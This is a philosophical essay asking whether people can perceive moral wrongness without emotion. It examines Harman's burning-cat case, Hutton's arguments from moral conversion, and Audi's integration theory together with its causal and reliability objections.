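# Moral Perception Without Emotion

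## What it means to perceive that something is wrong

Moral perception means perceiving that an act or situation has a moral property, such as being wrong or unjust. Philosophers ask whether people can do this and, if so, whether the senses and a trained understanding are enough or an emotion is also needed. For much of the twentieth century, English-speaking analytic philosophers assumed that nobody perceives moral properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) quotes W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1939 that we do not directly perceive rightness the way we perceive that a patch is yellow. Many philosophers now reject that assumption, though they disagree about what should replace it.

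Much of the discussion goes back to a case in Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and Observation* (1977). You round a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You do not have to work anything out, Harman wrote: "you can see that it is wrong." You certainly see the cat, the flames and the hoodlums, but it is much less clear that you also see the wrongness.

Harman accepted that you can observe that an act is wrong, because he counted any opinion that comes directly out of perceiving something as an observation. All observation in this sense draws on what the observer already believes. To see children burning a cat, you need to know about cats, gasoline, burning and the stages of human life, and someone who holds a moral view will observe wrongness in much the same way. Harman doubted whether such observations are evidence for anything moral. When a physicist sees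 a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", a good explanation of that thought includes a real proton. To explain your thought that burning the cat is wrong, we seem to need only the burning and your moral sensibility, not the actual wrongness of the act. This is a serious challenge, but it leaves open whether wrongness was part of your perceptual experience or only of the opinion that followed.

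### Seeing a wrong act, seeing its wrongness, judging it wrong

A dog that watched the cat burn would see a wrong act, but nobody would credit it with moral perception. Robert Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, compares this with seeing a beautiful painting, which does not guarantee seeing its beauty. In one of Audi's examples, we see a wrong act but at first miss its wrongness. We watch a domineering man shake hands with a smaller man of lower status, and we notice a hard squeeze and the redness it leaves. It strikes us only later that we witnessed intimidation.

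Seeing the wrongness of an act also differs from looking at the act and then judging it wrong. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the judgment can be instant. Sarah McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, describes a frustrated parent who strikes a child in a parking lot. You see the act as cruel, and it looks cruel. McGrath points out that this can be true even if cruelty is not part of your visual experience, because moral content might first appear in the judgment that the experience prompts.

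Everyday talk of "seeing" that something is wrong does not settle whether we perceive its wrongness. In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Pekka Väyrynen (2017) notes that we also "see" that one claim fails to entail another, and that a scientist may talk of "seeing" a proton when only the trail is visible. Väyrynen distinguishes an overall experience from the perceptual experience that forms part of it. If you are frightened in a dark forest full of strange noises, the fear and the sounds belong to one overall experience, but you do not hear the fear. Defenders and critics of moral perception can agree that the burning cat strikes you as wrong and that this changes your overall experience. They disagree about whether the wrongness belongs to the perceptual part. If it does, philosophers say that the perceptual experience has moral content.

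Audi also distinguishes seeing an injustice from seeing *that* an injustice is occurring. Seeing that something is so requires concepts. A small child with no concept of injustice might still be disturbed to see a feverish boy get medicine while a girl in the same condition gets none. Audi thinks this kind of sensitivity may help the child acquire the concept.

### Base properties, inference and the pine tree

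A wrong act is wrong because of its non-moral features, such as being a lie or a stabbing. Philosophers call these features the act's base properties. In Harman's case, they include the deliberate burning of an animal that can feel pain. Critics of moral perception grant that we often perceive base properties, but sight alone may not reveal all of them. When you watch one man slash another's tyres, you see the slashing, but you may already have known that the car belongs to the other man. Audi adds that you must also have some grasp of why destroying another person's property matters.

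Even if wrongness always rests on base properties, we may not have to infer it from them. A belief is non-inferential when it does not rest on other beliefs as premises. Audi uses the term to describe how a belief is supported, so a non-inferential belief can still follow any amount of processing in the brain. But Väyrynen observes that inferences can be implicit, so the fact that you noticed no reasoning when you rounded the corner does not prove that none took place.

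Philosophers ask a parallel question about whether we perceive high-level properties of ordinary objects. Nearly everyone accepts that vision represents colour, shape and motion, which philosophers call low-level properties. Väyrynen suggests defining a high-level property as one that we perceive, if at all, only by perceiving other properties. The standard example is being a pine tree. Suppose that someone who cannot tell pines from other trees learns to spot them at a glance. The forest now looks different to this person, and the pines stand out with a feeling of familiarity. Susanna Siegel argues that the best explanation of the change is that visual experience has come to represent some of the trees as pines. Her argument is only as strong as its advantage over rival explanations. One rival is that the learner sees the same colours and shapes as before and has only become quick to believe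 that a tree is a pine. In *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?*, Siegel (2006) distinguishes what a person comes to believe on the basis of perception from what perception itself represents, and holds that perception itself represents high-level properties.

Philosophers still dispute whether we can perceive that something is a pine tree. Voltolini (2026) reports in *The necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a higher level property* that the philosopher Tyler Burge denies that we can perceive natural kinds such as being a pine tree, because what makes something a pine is a hidden essence that science has to uncover. Burge does allow that we perceive some high-level properties, such as being food or one thing's colliding with another. It is not obvious which group wrongness belongs in. Wrongness is also higher-level than most of these examples, since many of the properties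 it depends on, such as deliberately causing pain, are themselves high-level. Even if we can perceive that something is a pine tree, it doesn't follow that we can perceive that something is wrong. Väyrynen grants, for the sake of argument, that perception represents high-level properties but still denies that it represents moral ones.

### Thin and thick properties

The examples so far have moved between wrongness and cruelty, which are different kinds of property. Wrong, right, good, bad, just and unjust are thin properties. Calling an act wrong condemns it but gives little idea of what happened. Thick properties, such as cruel, rude, kind and honest, seem to combine an evaluation with a good deal of description, so someone who hears of a rude gesture knows roughly what to picture.

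Thick properties look like much easier targets for perception. Jonathan Dancy, whom Väyrynen quotes, claims to perceive the courtesy or rudeness of a gesture, and few people outside philosophy would object. Väyrynen calls relying on such properties to defend moral perception appealing but risky. It is appealing because rudeness is close to features that everyone agrees we can perceive. However, philosophers disagree about whether words like "rude" carry an evaluation as part of their meaning. If they do not, perceiving rudeness is perceiving a social fact that we happen to dislike, which does not help the case for moral perception.

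Even if thick properties are fully evaluative, a second difficulty remains. You might plainly see that a reply was rude and still wonder whether it was wrong, perhaps because the other person had been bullying someone. In *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, Faraci (2014) argues more generally that perceiving thick properties could support a purely perceptual account of moral knowledge only if our knowledge of right and wrong rests on our knowledge of thick properties, which Faraci highly doubts. Wrongness and injustice are therefore the harder test. A theory that shows only that we can see cruelty must still explain how we get from there to wrongness.

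### Four meanings of "without emotion"

Suppose that four bystanders round Harman's corner and each comes to believe, without inference, that the burning is wrong. They differ in what they feel:

- Anna feels horror, and would tell you so if you asked.
- Ben is also having an emotional reaction, but it is too faint for him to notice. He would sincerely deny feeling anything.
- Clara has a conscious sense that something is out of place, that this is no way to treat a cat. She has no emotion.
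- David has no feeling about the act of any kind. He sees what is going on and registers that it is wrong.

Ben, Clara and David might all describe themselves as unemotional, but only Clara and David would be right. Philosophers who identify moral experience with emotion could use Ben's case to answer an objection. As McGrath reports, critics say that people can apparently make a justified moral judgment while feeling nothing at all. One reply is that the judgment was either unjustified or inferential. Another is that the person, like Ben, had an emotion without realising it. The second reply could be true in any given case, but if a sincere denial isn't evidence against an emotion, something else has to count for or against its presence. Otherwise the reply will fit every case equally well.

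Clara's position matters most to Audi. In his theory, moral perception involves a felt sense of the act's moral character, which may be emotional but need not be. It can be revulsion, or it can be what Audi calls felt unfittingness, as when we see boys and girls with the same infection receive unequal medical supplies. But felt unfittingness may not be free of emotion. McGrath describes a similar reaction in children as young as fifteen months, who show surprise and look longer when a situation is in some way normatively "off", and she classes it as affective. Affect covers any pull or repulsion, including reactions too simple to count as full emotions, so McGrath and Audi could both be right. If felt unfittingness is a mild emotion, however, then Clara's case differs from Anna's only in intensity, and it is no counterexample to the view that only emotion gives us perception-like access to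 value.

Another possibility is that Clara is consciously judging that something is wrong. Some philosophers think that judging has a conscious character of its own, apart from any emotion. Kriegel, in *Moral Phenomenology*, contrasts consciously judging that genocide is wrong with feeling indignant about it. In the judgment, wrongness is part of *what* one experiences, while in the indignation it is part of *how* one experiences the genocide. If Clara is only judging, and not perceiving, her case shows that moral thought can be unemotional, which is a weaker result than showing that moral perception can be.

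David is the extreme case. Audi holds that every perception appears in consciousness in some way and that moral perception includes a felt moral element, so David would not qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* attributes to McGrath's earlier work the theory that a moral belief is perceptually justified when a trained perceptual system reliably tracks the moral facts. David might do better on this theory because, as stated, it requires reliability but not feeling.

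### Why philosophers want moral perception

The main attraction of moral perception is that it would answer an old problem about justification. Suppose you believe that the hoodlums are acting wrongly, and someone asks what supports your belief. You might cite the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for fun, but they can then ask what supports the principle. This chain of beliefs will go on forever or loop back on itself unless it reaches something that can justify a belief without needing support from another belief.

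Rationalists end the chain of justification with principles that reason can establish independently of experience, and on many versions of the view the basic principles are self-evident. Experience then has a minor role. On the rationalist picture, as James Hutton (2022) describes it in *Moral Experience*, we perceive the non-moral features of a situation and apply principles we already have to them. Many philosophers doubt that reason can supply such principles, or that principles could capture everything we recognise in particular cases. Coherentists instead hold that moral beliefs support one another, with no fixed stopping point. Hutton sets this view aside because a thoroughly reprehensible outlook can also be coherent.

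Ordinary perception can end a chain of justification. If you see a cat on the mat, you are justified in believing that there is one, and you need no principle about cats and mats. Defenders of moral perception say the same can happen with wrongness. On this view, particular judgments come first. Someone sees that a father's hug is good, and later concludes that such hugs usually are. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this would also explain how people who have never theorised about ethics can have justified moral beliefs. As with other perception, new information can overturn the justification, such as something damning about the father.

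Perception can end the chain of justification for moral beliefs only if two conditions hold. First, many defenders accept that an experience can immediately justify a belief only if the experience itself represents the content of that belief, which is why much of the work on the topic asks whether wrongness is part of the experience or only of the judgment. Second, the experience's power to justify must not depend on earlier moral beliefs. If the burning looks wrong to you only because you already believe that hurting animals is wrong, a critic can ask what justifies that earlier belief, and the chain continues.

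None of this favours the senses over the emotions. In *Unreliable Emotions & Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton grounds ethical knowledge in emotional experience for the same reason: it offers a non-inferential route and so avoids the regress. Both camps want moral experience to provide non-inferential knowledge, but they disagree about which mental state can do so.

One side holds that emotion is our only perception-like access to value, so we register the wrongness of what the hoodlums do by feeling something like horror or indignation. The other holds that a trained observer can perceive that wrongness through sensory and cognitive capacities working together, with or without feeling any emotion.

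## The case that only emotion perceives value

Philosophers who think we perceive value through emotion often start from a theory of what emotions are. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, describes a huge dog leaping towards you on a lonely mountain lane. You see and hear the dog and appraise it as a threat. Your heart pounds, your eyes widen, you feel a pang, your attention fixes on the dog, and you want to run away or strike back. Theories of emotion differ over which of these are essential to your fear.

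According to the perceptual theory of emotion, your fear of a dog is a perception of it as dangerous, or something very like one. Likewise, anger at a friend who revealed your secret presents the friend as having wronged you. Tappolet supports the theory by arguing that emotions, like sensory experiences, have a felt character, are not under our direct control, and can persist when we know better. Two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them, and you can still fear a mouse that you know is harmless. Cowan (2012), in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, quotes Sabine Döring, another defender of the theory, who says that there is no contradiction in judging yourself safe while feeling afraid. If fear of the mouse were simply the judgment that it is dangerous, you would contradict yourself by also judging it harmless.

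Sabine Roeser also thinks that emotions give us direct access to moral facts, but her theory is not strictly perceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) reports her view that moral emotions are both value judgments and affective states.

The perceptual theory does not entail that emotion is our only access to value. It is a theory of what emotions are, and Cowan separates it from the further claim that emotions justify ethical beliefs. You could accept the theory and reject that claim, because emotions might differ from sight in ways that matter for justification. It makes sense to ask why you are afraid of a dog, but odd to ask why you see one. Even if emotions do justify ethical beliefs, they might be only one of several sources of justification, just as we perceive shape by touch as well as sight. Naar (2023), in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*,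 notes that advocates of the perceptual theory commonly assume that emotion is our most fundamental access to value, although the theory is strictly compatible with denying this. If these advocates are right, a creature without emotions would be blind to important aspects of the world.

### Three versions of the emotion-only claim

The claim that emotion is our only perception-like access to value could mean at least three things. Philosophers do not usually separate them, and the labels below are not standard.

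- The presentation version: every mental state that presents value to us without inference is an emotion.
- The acquisition version: nobody could acquire the capacity to perceive value without emotion.
- The appreciation version: only emotion lets us appreciate value, as opposed to merely knowing that it is there.

If David, the bystander who feels nothing about the burning cat, could exist and isn't inferring the wrongness, then the presentation version is false. The acquisition version could still be true, because David may have learned to recognise cruelty through the horror he felt as a child. Some philosophers think that certain moral concepts are acquired this way. Hutton mentions the suggestion that rudeness is a "historically affective concept", one that people can acquire only on the basis of emotion.

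The appreciation version could also be true, because David may be missing something even if his belief is correct. *Moral Sentimentalism* reports that Adam Pelser compares people who cannot feel awe with colour-blind people. A colour-blind person can learn from others that an object is red without being acquainted with its redness, and someone incapable of awe can learn in the same way that something is sublime. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, makes a similar point about psychopaths, who may be able to make genuine moral judgments although the wrongness of an act is never manifest in their experience. The appreciation version therefore allows that an unemotional observer can know that an act is wrong, and denies only that knowing this is all there is to grasping its wrongness.

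### Fred, Barney and Wilma

Hutton's 2022 argument supports the presentation version, but only for moral properties. It does not depend on the perceptual theory of emotion. Hutton finds it implausible that emotions are literally perceptions, and contrasts them with perceptions that involve no emotion. Hutton uses "moral experience" for whatever mental state our non-inferential, experience-based moral beliefs rest on, and argues that if there are such experiences, they are emotions.

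The main case, which Hutton takes from a 1983 paper by Richard Werner, is about a utilitarian called Fred. Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Fred has read the objection that his theory would permit slavery in some circumstances, and he accepts that it would. He thinks slavery is wrong in most actual societies, but that in a few cases the benefits could outweigh the suffering. Then he watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about slavery in America. He decides that slavery is obviously wrong and that utilitarianism must be false.

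Fred undergoes a moral conversion, in which an experience leads him to a moral belief that conflicts with the principles he held. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, discusses a real example. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that allowed capital punishment. He then saw an execution in Paris, heard the severed head hit the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify the execution.

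Conversions seem to rule out the explanation that people are applying a principle too quickly to notice, as you might be in Harman's case. Fred's principles support the opposite judgment. He has also thought about slavery at length, so the series probably doesn't just remind him of a self-evident principle he had missed. Nicholas Sturgeon has replied that Fred must have unconsciously held anti-utilitarian principles all along. Hutton finds it uncharitable to attribute contradictory beliefs to everyone who gives up a moral theory. That is a fair complaint, but people often hold conflicting beliefs, so charity alone doesn't refute Sturgeon.

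Hutton then changes the case in two ways. Barney starts with Fred's beliefs and watches the same series, but he lacks emotional empathy. He understands what the characters think and feel but feels nothing himself. Hutton thinks it highly unlikely that Barney would change his mind about slavery. He might learn something about the inner lives of enslaved people and draw new conclusions from his existing principles, perhaps about reparations, but he would be inferring them.

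Wilma starts with the same beliefs as Fred, and she has ordinary emotions. Instead of watching the series, she reads the novel it's based on, and the novel changes her mind just as the series changed Fred's. She sees words on a page but doesn't see or hear any of the events.

Hutton draws three observations from these cases:

- Fred's moral experience coincides with strong emotions, such as horror and anguish.
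- If we take away the emotions, as in Barney's case, the moral experience disappears.
- If we keep the emotions but take away the perception of the events, as in Wilma's case, the moral experience remains.

The same pattern appears in a case from David McNaughton. Pius condemns all unmarried couples who live together. He comes to admire the couple next door, and then learns that they are unmarried because one of them cannot get a divorce. He finds he cannot regard their relationship as wrong. Hutton thinks a neighbour with no bond to the couple would go on condemning them, but that Pius would have changed his mind even if he had known them only through letters.

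### Why Hutton prefers emotion to perception

If moral experiences are emotions, all three observations follow. Hutton concedes that a defender of moral perception could also explain them by treating emotion as a cause of moral perception. On that account, Fred sees the events on the screen, the sight horrifies him, and his horror makes him perceive them as wrong. Barney never feels the horror, so he never perceives the wrongness. Hutton gives three reasons to prefer the view that moral experiences are emotions.

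The explanation that appeals only to emotion is simpler, because both explanations include an emotion but the perceptual one adds a step from the emotion to a moral perception. That step also looks redundant, since an emotion already represents its object as good or bad in some way and people often form evaluative beliefs by consulting their feelings, which would leave nothing for a moral perception to explain.

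The third ground is plausibility. We know that shocking scenes and books arouse emotions, and there is evidence that emotions influence moral beliefs, but in 2022 Hutton knew of no evidence that emotions produce perceptions with moral content. The perceptual explanation is also hard to apply to Wilma, because she would have to perceive that an act is wrong without seeing or hearing it. You cannot see that something is a pine tree, for example, without seeing its shape or colour.

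Hutton also has to exclude states that are neither perceptions nor emotions. One candidate is a special kind of moral intuition, but it would have to depend on emotion to fit the observations, and it would be a new kind of mental state that we have little reason to believe in. Another possibility is that emotion only directs Fred's attention to non-moral facts, which then support his new belief. Hutton replies that Fred was already fully aware of the suffering that slavery causes but thought something could outweigh it.

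### What Barney's case supports

This argument depends mostly on Barney's case. Fred's case shows that emotion and moral experience can occur together, and Wilma's suggests that emotion can be enough without perception. Neither is a reason to think that emotion is *necessary*, which is the emotion-only claim.

Hutton stipulates that Barney feels nothing, but only predicts that he would keep his old beliefs. Hutton supports this prediction with evidence that people who lack emotional empathy struggle to form independent moral judgments unless they have rules to apply, although some researchers attribute the difficulty to their reasoning rather than their emotions. Even if the prediction is right, Barney differs from Fred with his emotions switched off for an evening, because Barney lacks an ordinary capacity for empathy and may have lacked it since childhood. If people learn to recognise wrongs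 partly through emotion, Barney may have missed that training. His case would then support the acquisition version and leave the presentation version open.

A better comparison would be someone with an ordinary emotional history who watches *Roots* while numb from exhaustion or medication. Hutton chooses Barney because it is hard to imagine a person with normal emotional capacities watching such scenes unmoved. But a numb viewer does not seem especially hard to imagine, and it is much less obvious that this viewer would miss the wrongness than that Barney would.

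Hutton's argument about Barney also falls short of the second observation. Hutton argues that once the emotion is gone, we no longer have any reason to think that a moral experience occurs, which is weaker than showing that none occurs. Hutton detects moral experiences mainly through conversions, which reveal only the experiences that conflict with a person's principles. If an unemotional observer perceives a wrong that her principles already condemn, she will form the same belief that she could have inferred from them, so her behaviour won't show that she perceived it. Conversions may therefore be an unrepresentative sample of moral experiences. It could take strong emotion to overturn a moral theory that someone has defended for years, but no emotion to notice that one child has received less medicine than another.

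The support for Hutton's verdict is weaker in Pius's case. Hutton cites no evidence about the neighbour who forms no bond with the couple. The two cases also differ in more than emotion, since someone who never befriends the couple probably sees less of how they treat each other. Michael DePaul, who collected other examples of experiences that changed people's moral outlooks, doubted that all of them involved emotion. Hutton is confident that the view can accommodate DePaul's examples but does not go through them.

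Fred's utilitarianism already condemned slavery in most actual societies, so he could have felt or perceived that the slavery in *Roots* was wrong without contradicting his theory. In his conversion, he gives up the belief that slavery could be justified in other circumstances, ones the series does not show. It is hard to see how horror at particular scenes could represent such a general claim, and perceiving the scenes as wrong would not do so either. On either account, Fred probably needs some reasoning to get from what he watched to what he now believes.

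### Fiction and thought experiments

Wilma's case illustrates a broader objection to moral perception. We respond to imagined wrongs much as we respond to witnessed ones. Hardly anyone who discusses Harman's burning cat has seen a cat on fire. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, and they think so just from considering the case. Kauppinen classes such responses as appearances that are spontaneous and compelling, like perceptual ones, but that come from thinking about a proposition rather than from the senses. If something other than perception explains our responses to imagined wrongs, it might also explain our responses to the wrongs we see.

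The objection shows only that some of our non-inferential moral beliefs do not come from perception. You can work out from a written description that a tree is a pine, but this is no reason to doubt that people also recognise pines by sight. A defender of moral perception can say that Fred comes to believe that slavery is wrong by perceiving its wrongness, while Wilma comes to believe it in another way. Perception needs to justify only some moral beliefs to end a chain of justification, since those beliefs can then support others. Hutton makes this reply easy to overlook by defining moral experience in a way that assumes a single kind of state underlies all the cases.

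However, Fred and Wilma start with the same beliefs, encounter the same story and reach the same conclusion. It would be a little surprising if two different kinds of mental state had changed their minds. And if Wilma's horror is enough to change her mind, Fred's should be enough to change his. The reply allows that Fred might perceive the wrongness, but gives us no reason to believe that he does.

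Another reply is that Wilma perceives the wrongness in her mind's eye. Hutton constructs a version of this reply from Jennifer Church's account of moral perception. According to Church, perceiving a moral property already involves imagining different ways of going on from the present situation, within limits set by the moral principles we believe. If every morally possible way of going on involves a certain type of action, such as pulling a drowning child out of a pond, we perceive that action as obligatory. To cover Wilma, we need only add that someone can start from an imagined situation as well as a perceived one.

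Hutton answers that this account cannot explain a conversion. Wilma's principles allow slavery when the benefits are large enough. She can imagine a society that gives enslaved people drugs to remove all their physical and emotional pain and uses their labour for the good of everyone else. This is morally possible under her principles, so imagining it will not make slavery seem wrong in itself to her.

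This is a good objection to Church's account, but it has little to do with imagination. Fred has the same principles as Wilma, so the account cannot explain his conversion either, even though he watches the events on a screen. The problem comes from letting a person's existing principles determine what they can perceive.

Hutton considers whether past experience could instead explain how Wilma can imagine slavery as wrong, since she may have perceived similar things as wrong before. Hutton finds this implausible, because fiction can change our minds about things we have never witnessed. But the past cases might not need to be very similar. Someone who learned to recognise humiliation in a school playground may well recognise it in a novel about a plantation. The harder problem for this reply is that Wilma already knew that slavery was humiliating and cruel, so her past experience would have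 to explain why she now thinks that no benefit could outweigh the cruelty.

### Emotion as a cause of moral perception

Hutton has since become more sympathetic to the rival explanation. *Emotion-enriched moral perception* explores the hypothesis that emotions can alter perceptual experience so that it has moral content. This would be a case of cognitive penetration, in which beliefs, desires or emotions shape perceptual experience. On this hypothesis, Tolstoy's horror leads him to see and hear the execution as forbidden.

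All three grounds for preferring emotion look weaker as a result. Hutton still thinks the purely emotional account is simpler, but says that arguments from simplicity "should not be given undue weight", because complex interactions between processes are common in the brain. On plausibility, Hutton now cites studies suggesting that emotions change how things look, such as one in which social rejection made other people appear closer. Hutton calls the hypothesis promising but not established, since the emotions may only have redirected people's attention. The rejection study also concerned how close people appear, which is very different from whether an act appears wrong.

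Hutton answers that a perception shaped by emotion need not be redundant, because it might do something the emotion cannot. Some philosophers think that an emotion such as guilt evaluates its object through the kind of attitude it is, without representing the object as wrong. If they are right, and if a state can justify a belief about wrongness only if it represents wrongness, then guilt by itself could not justify the belief that an execution is wrong, but a perception shaped by guilt could.

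If conversions work this way, the presentation version is false, because a perception, not an emotion, presents the wrongness. But the perception still arises from an emotion, so this does little to help those who think we can perceive wrongness without emotion. They need to show that we shouldn't expect every unemotional observer to fail to respond as Barney does, and to explain what a better observer would have that he lacks.

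## Audi's theory: seeing an injustice through the facts that make it one

Barney sees everything Fred sees in *Roots*, but if Hutton is right, he finishes the series with the same moral views he started with. Robert Audi's integration theory is one account of what Barney is missing. On this theory, someone who perceives an injustice sees the base properties of an act and has a conscious sense of the injustice that rests on them, and the two form a single experience. If Audi is right that this sense need not be an emotion, there can be observers like Clara, and the presentation version of the emotion-only claim is false.

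### Perceiving one thing by perceiving another

Audi's theory starts from the general point that we perceive many things by perceiving something else. You see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves, but you do not see the shape and colour by seeing anything else. Light has to reach your eyes first, but its arrival causes you to see and is not itself something you see.

Audi compares this with action. You greet a friend by raising your hand, but you do not raise your hand by doing anything else. Some muscles have to contract, but most people can contract those muscles only by moving the hand. Greeting the friend is like seeing the tree, and raising your hand is like seeing the tree's shape and colour. Audi calls raising your hand a basic action and seeing shape and colour a basic perception. What is basic can vary between species, and Audi doubts that any level is basic for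 every perceiver.

Audi therefore distinguishes perceptual from perceptible properties. Perceptual properties, such as colour, shape and motion, are those we perceive at the basic level. Perceptible properties include these and whatever we can perceive only by way of them. Audi holds that injustice is perceptible but not perceptual, so he agrees with critics who say that we never sense injustice the way we sense red.

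The comparison with action shows that there is nothing odd about perceiving one thing by perceiving another, but it does not show that we can perceive injustice this way. Raising a hand counts as a greeting partly because of a convention, and a visitor who didn't know the convention could watch the whole gesture without seeing a greeting. A critic might say that sight alone doesn't reveal injustice either, and that the observer has to supply the rest from their own understanding.

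Another worry is that an experience of injustice doesn't seem to depict anything. If you feel a box in the dark, your sensations give you a kind of map of its size and shape. Audi calls this kind of perception cartographic. Suppose the United Nations sets out boxes of food in a symmetrical pattern, for equal distribution to needy families. You could map the boxes, but not the justice of the distribution. Audi replies that perception doesn't have to be cartographic. It is less tempting to demand a picture when we consider senses other than vision, since nobody expects one when they hear a lie or feel a stab in the back.

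### The unequal boxes

In Audi's main example of the theory at work, families in equal need are standing in line for food, one box each, and a family smaller than the others gets a larger box. Audi describes the case in a few lines. Spelled out, it has roughly five stages:

1. You see colours, shapes and movements.
2. By seeing these, you see people, boxes, and one box that is bigger than the rest. You now perceive some of the base properties. You have to know others already or pick them up from the context, such as that the boxes contain food and that the families are equally needy.
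3. You sense that the large box does not fit the small family's need. This is what Audi calls felt unfittingness.
4. You experience the injustice as connected to the disparity. You do not just have a bad feeling about the scene.
5. You are now disposed to believe that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives more to one family in the same needy position.

The moral perception is complete by the fourth stage. Audi thinks you would have perceived the injustice even if you were too distracted to form the belief. If you do form it, the belief is non-inferential.

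The second stage depends on background knowledge, as in the case of the slashed tyres. A passer-by who didn't know that the families were equally needy would see the same boxes and might sense nothing wrong. Critics suspect that the observer uses this knowledge as a premise in a fast inference, but Audi denies this.

Your sense of injustice can also be mistaken. The larger box is fair if the small family is collecting food for a neighbour who cannot walk. Audi allows for moral misperception, such as when two friends plan a vigorous exchange and an onlooker mistakes it for intimidation. The theory also covers positive cases. If a health worker takes over an unequal distribution of medicine and corrects it, you may have a sense of *fittingness*, as though a balance had been restored.

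### The causal objection

When you see a tree, the tree helps to cause your experience, and many philosophers think that all perception requires a causal link of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that nobody can perceive a moral property, because nobody can stand in the right causal relation to one. This objection is closely related to Harman's doubt about moral observations.

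Audi does not claim that injustice causes anything. Suppose you recognise your friend Rosaria in an airport. The property of being Rosaria does not cause you to recognise her. Mostly her colours and shapes do, yet you still see Rosaria. In the same way, the base properties of an unjust act cause you to perceive its injustice. Audi (2010), in *Moral perception and moral knowledge*, had already tried to explain how we could perceive injustice if it is not a causal property.

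Audi also argues that some ordinary properties seem to cause nothing by themselves. A ball rolls because it is spherical, and it has a shape because it is spherical, but having some shape or other doesn't seem to make it do anything. This helps to show that a property can be real without being causal. The example is less helpful on perception, because being spherical is one way of having a shape. It is much less obvious that handing out unequal boxes is related to injustice in that way, and Audi does not insist that it is.

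Justin McBrayer, whose replies the encyclopedia summarises, argues that the objection fails whichever of three popular views of moral properties is correct:

- Moral properties might be like colours. The brownness of a chair may not itself cause your experience, but other properties of the chair do, and in good light you still see that it is brown. Similarly, in good conditions the base properties of a father's hug could let you perceive its goodness.
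- Moral properties might be identical to natural properties. We would then perceive them in whatever way we perceive those natural properties.
- Moral properties might be non-natural. In that case they have no effects, but they still cannot vary unless the natural facts vary. McBrayer thinks that perception needs a causal link only to make sure that our beliefs do not match the facts by accident, and that this dependence on the natural facts is enough to do so.

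The first reply may help the emotional side more than Audi's. Good conditions for seeing colour include a perceiver with a certain kind of visual system. If moral properties are like colours, good conditions for perceiving them may include a perceiver with certain feelings. The second reply is straightforward if the view it relies on is true, and Audi says the integration theory would then be easier to defend. But he thinks moral properties are not natural, so he needs something like the third reply.

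Crow (2014) argues in *The Mystery of Moral Perception* that this kind of reply doesn't explain why moral perception is reliable, which is the main thing we want explained. When you touch a tomato, your perceptual system has to reproduce the roundness that affects your hand, but when you see the burning cat, it would have to *add* wrongness, which never affected you. To add wrongness in the right cases, it must follow what Crow calls bridge principles, which link natural properties to moral ones, even if you have never thought of these principles.

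Crow imagines a person whose perceptual system follows a false bridge principle, so that they perceive rightness whenever someone tortures a baby. This person is in causal contact with the same natural facts as you are, so causal contact cannot explain why only your perceptions are accurate.

A defender might answer that ordinary perception also relies on bridge principles. You experience a tomato as having a back, although only its front reflects light into your eyes. Crow replies that defenders still haven't explained why the moral principles we follow are reliable. Crow doesn't try to show that the two cases differ, but they seem to. You can walk around a tomato, and if your perceptual system regularly got the backs of things wrong, you would find out. If rightness has no effects, it is hard to see what would correct a system that represented torture as right.

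Robert Cowan raised a related worry, suggesting that moral perception gets its power to justify from the perceiver's prior grasp of a link between moral and non-moral properties. Audi replies that we can be sensitive to what makes acts wrong without believing or even understanding any such link. A child who sees a stabbing can have good reason to think the attacker is doing wrong without having the general belief that stabbings are wrong. Audi seems right about what the child needs to believe, but his reply does not answer Crow, who asks why the child's perceptual system follows a true principle and not a false one.

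Audi appeals to a necessary connection between properties like being a stabbing and being wrong to explain the reliability of moral perception. If the connection is necessary, anyone who responds to stabbings as wrong will be right every time. But the connection doesn't explain why people respond to them as wrong.

Crow concludes that moral perception, even if it occurs, is no less mysterious than the rationalist's knowledge of moral principles, and so gives us no reason to abandon rationalism. Crow also doubts that we can distinguish Audi's sense of injustice from a rational intuition, since both are faint and can depend on seeing a particular case. For example, if Jones reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, you can just "see" that Jones does not know what time it is, although a rationalist would say that you know this through reason, not sight.

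Audi can accept much of this because he is a rationalist about basic moral principles. It is a much bigger problem for philosophers who hoped that moral perception would let them do without rationalism.

### Seeing anger

Audi uses anger to show that we perceive things other than colours and shapes. You see that a man is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him scream. A good actor could fake both, but Audi thinks we can still see real anger, just as we can see live models even though a well-made mannequin can pass for one. If we can perceive anger this way, perhaps we can also perceive injustice by seeing unequal boxes.

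Audi points out that we see the man's anger through something it produces, his red face, but we see the injustice through the unequal boxes that make the distribution unjust. He thinks this difference does not matter, because perception is partly a way of taking in information, and we can learn about a thing from what guarantees it as well as from what it produces.

Kauppinen, in a review of Audi's book *Moral Perception*, thinks the difference does matter. Even if someone's anger depends entirely on what is happening in her brain, you could not see that she was angry by looking at a brain scan. A trained scientist might learn to recognise anger from scans without pausing to think, but Kauppinen does not count this as perceiving it. A reliable connection isn't enough either, since you cannot see a ship by seeing only its wake.

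Audi's best reply is that moral properties are more closely tied to natural facts than anger is to the brain. He holds that moral properties are anchored in natural ones, and that being a violent stabbing partly constitutes the wrong. We see some things by seeing what constitutes them. In an example Kauppinen takes from Terence Cuneo, you see a home run by seeing, among other things, the ball go over the stands. But Kauppinen argues that if moral properties are not natural properties, they are probably less closely tied to natural facts than anger is to the brain.

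The brain-scan example shows that seeing what guarantees something is not always a way of seeing the thing itself, but it leaves open that it sometimes is. Kauppinen admits to being unsure why the trained scientist does not perceive anger. Without an answer, it is difficult to say whether seeing the facts that make something unjust is a way of seeing the injustice.

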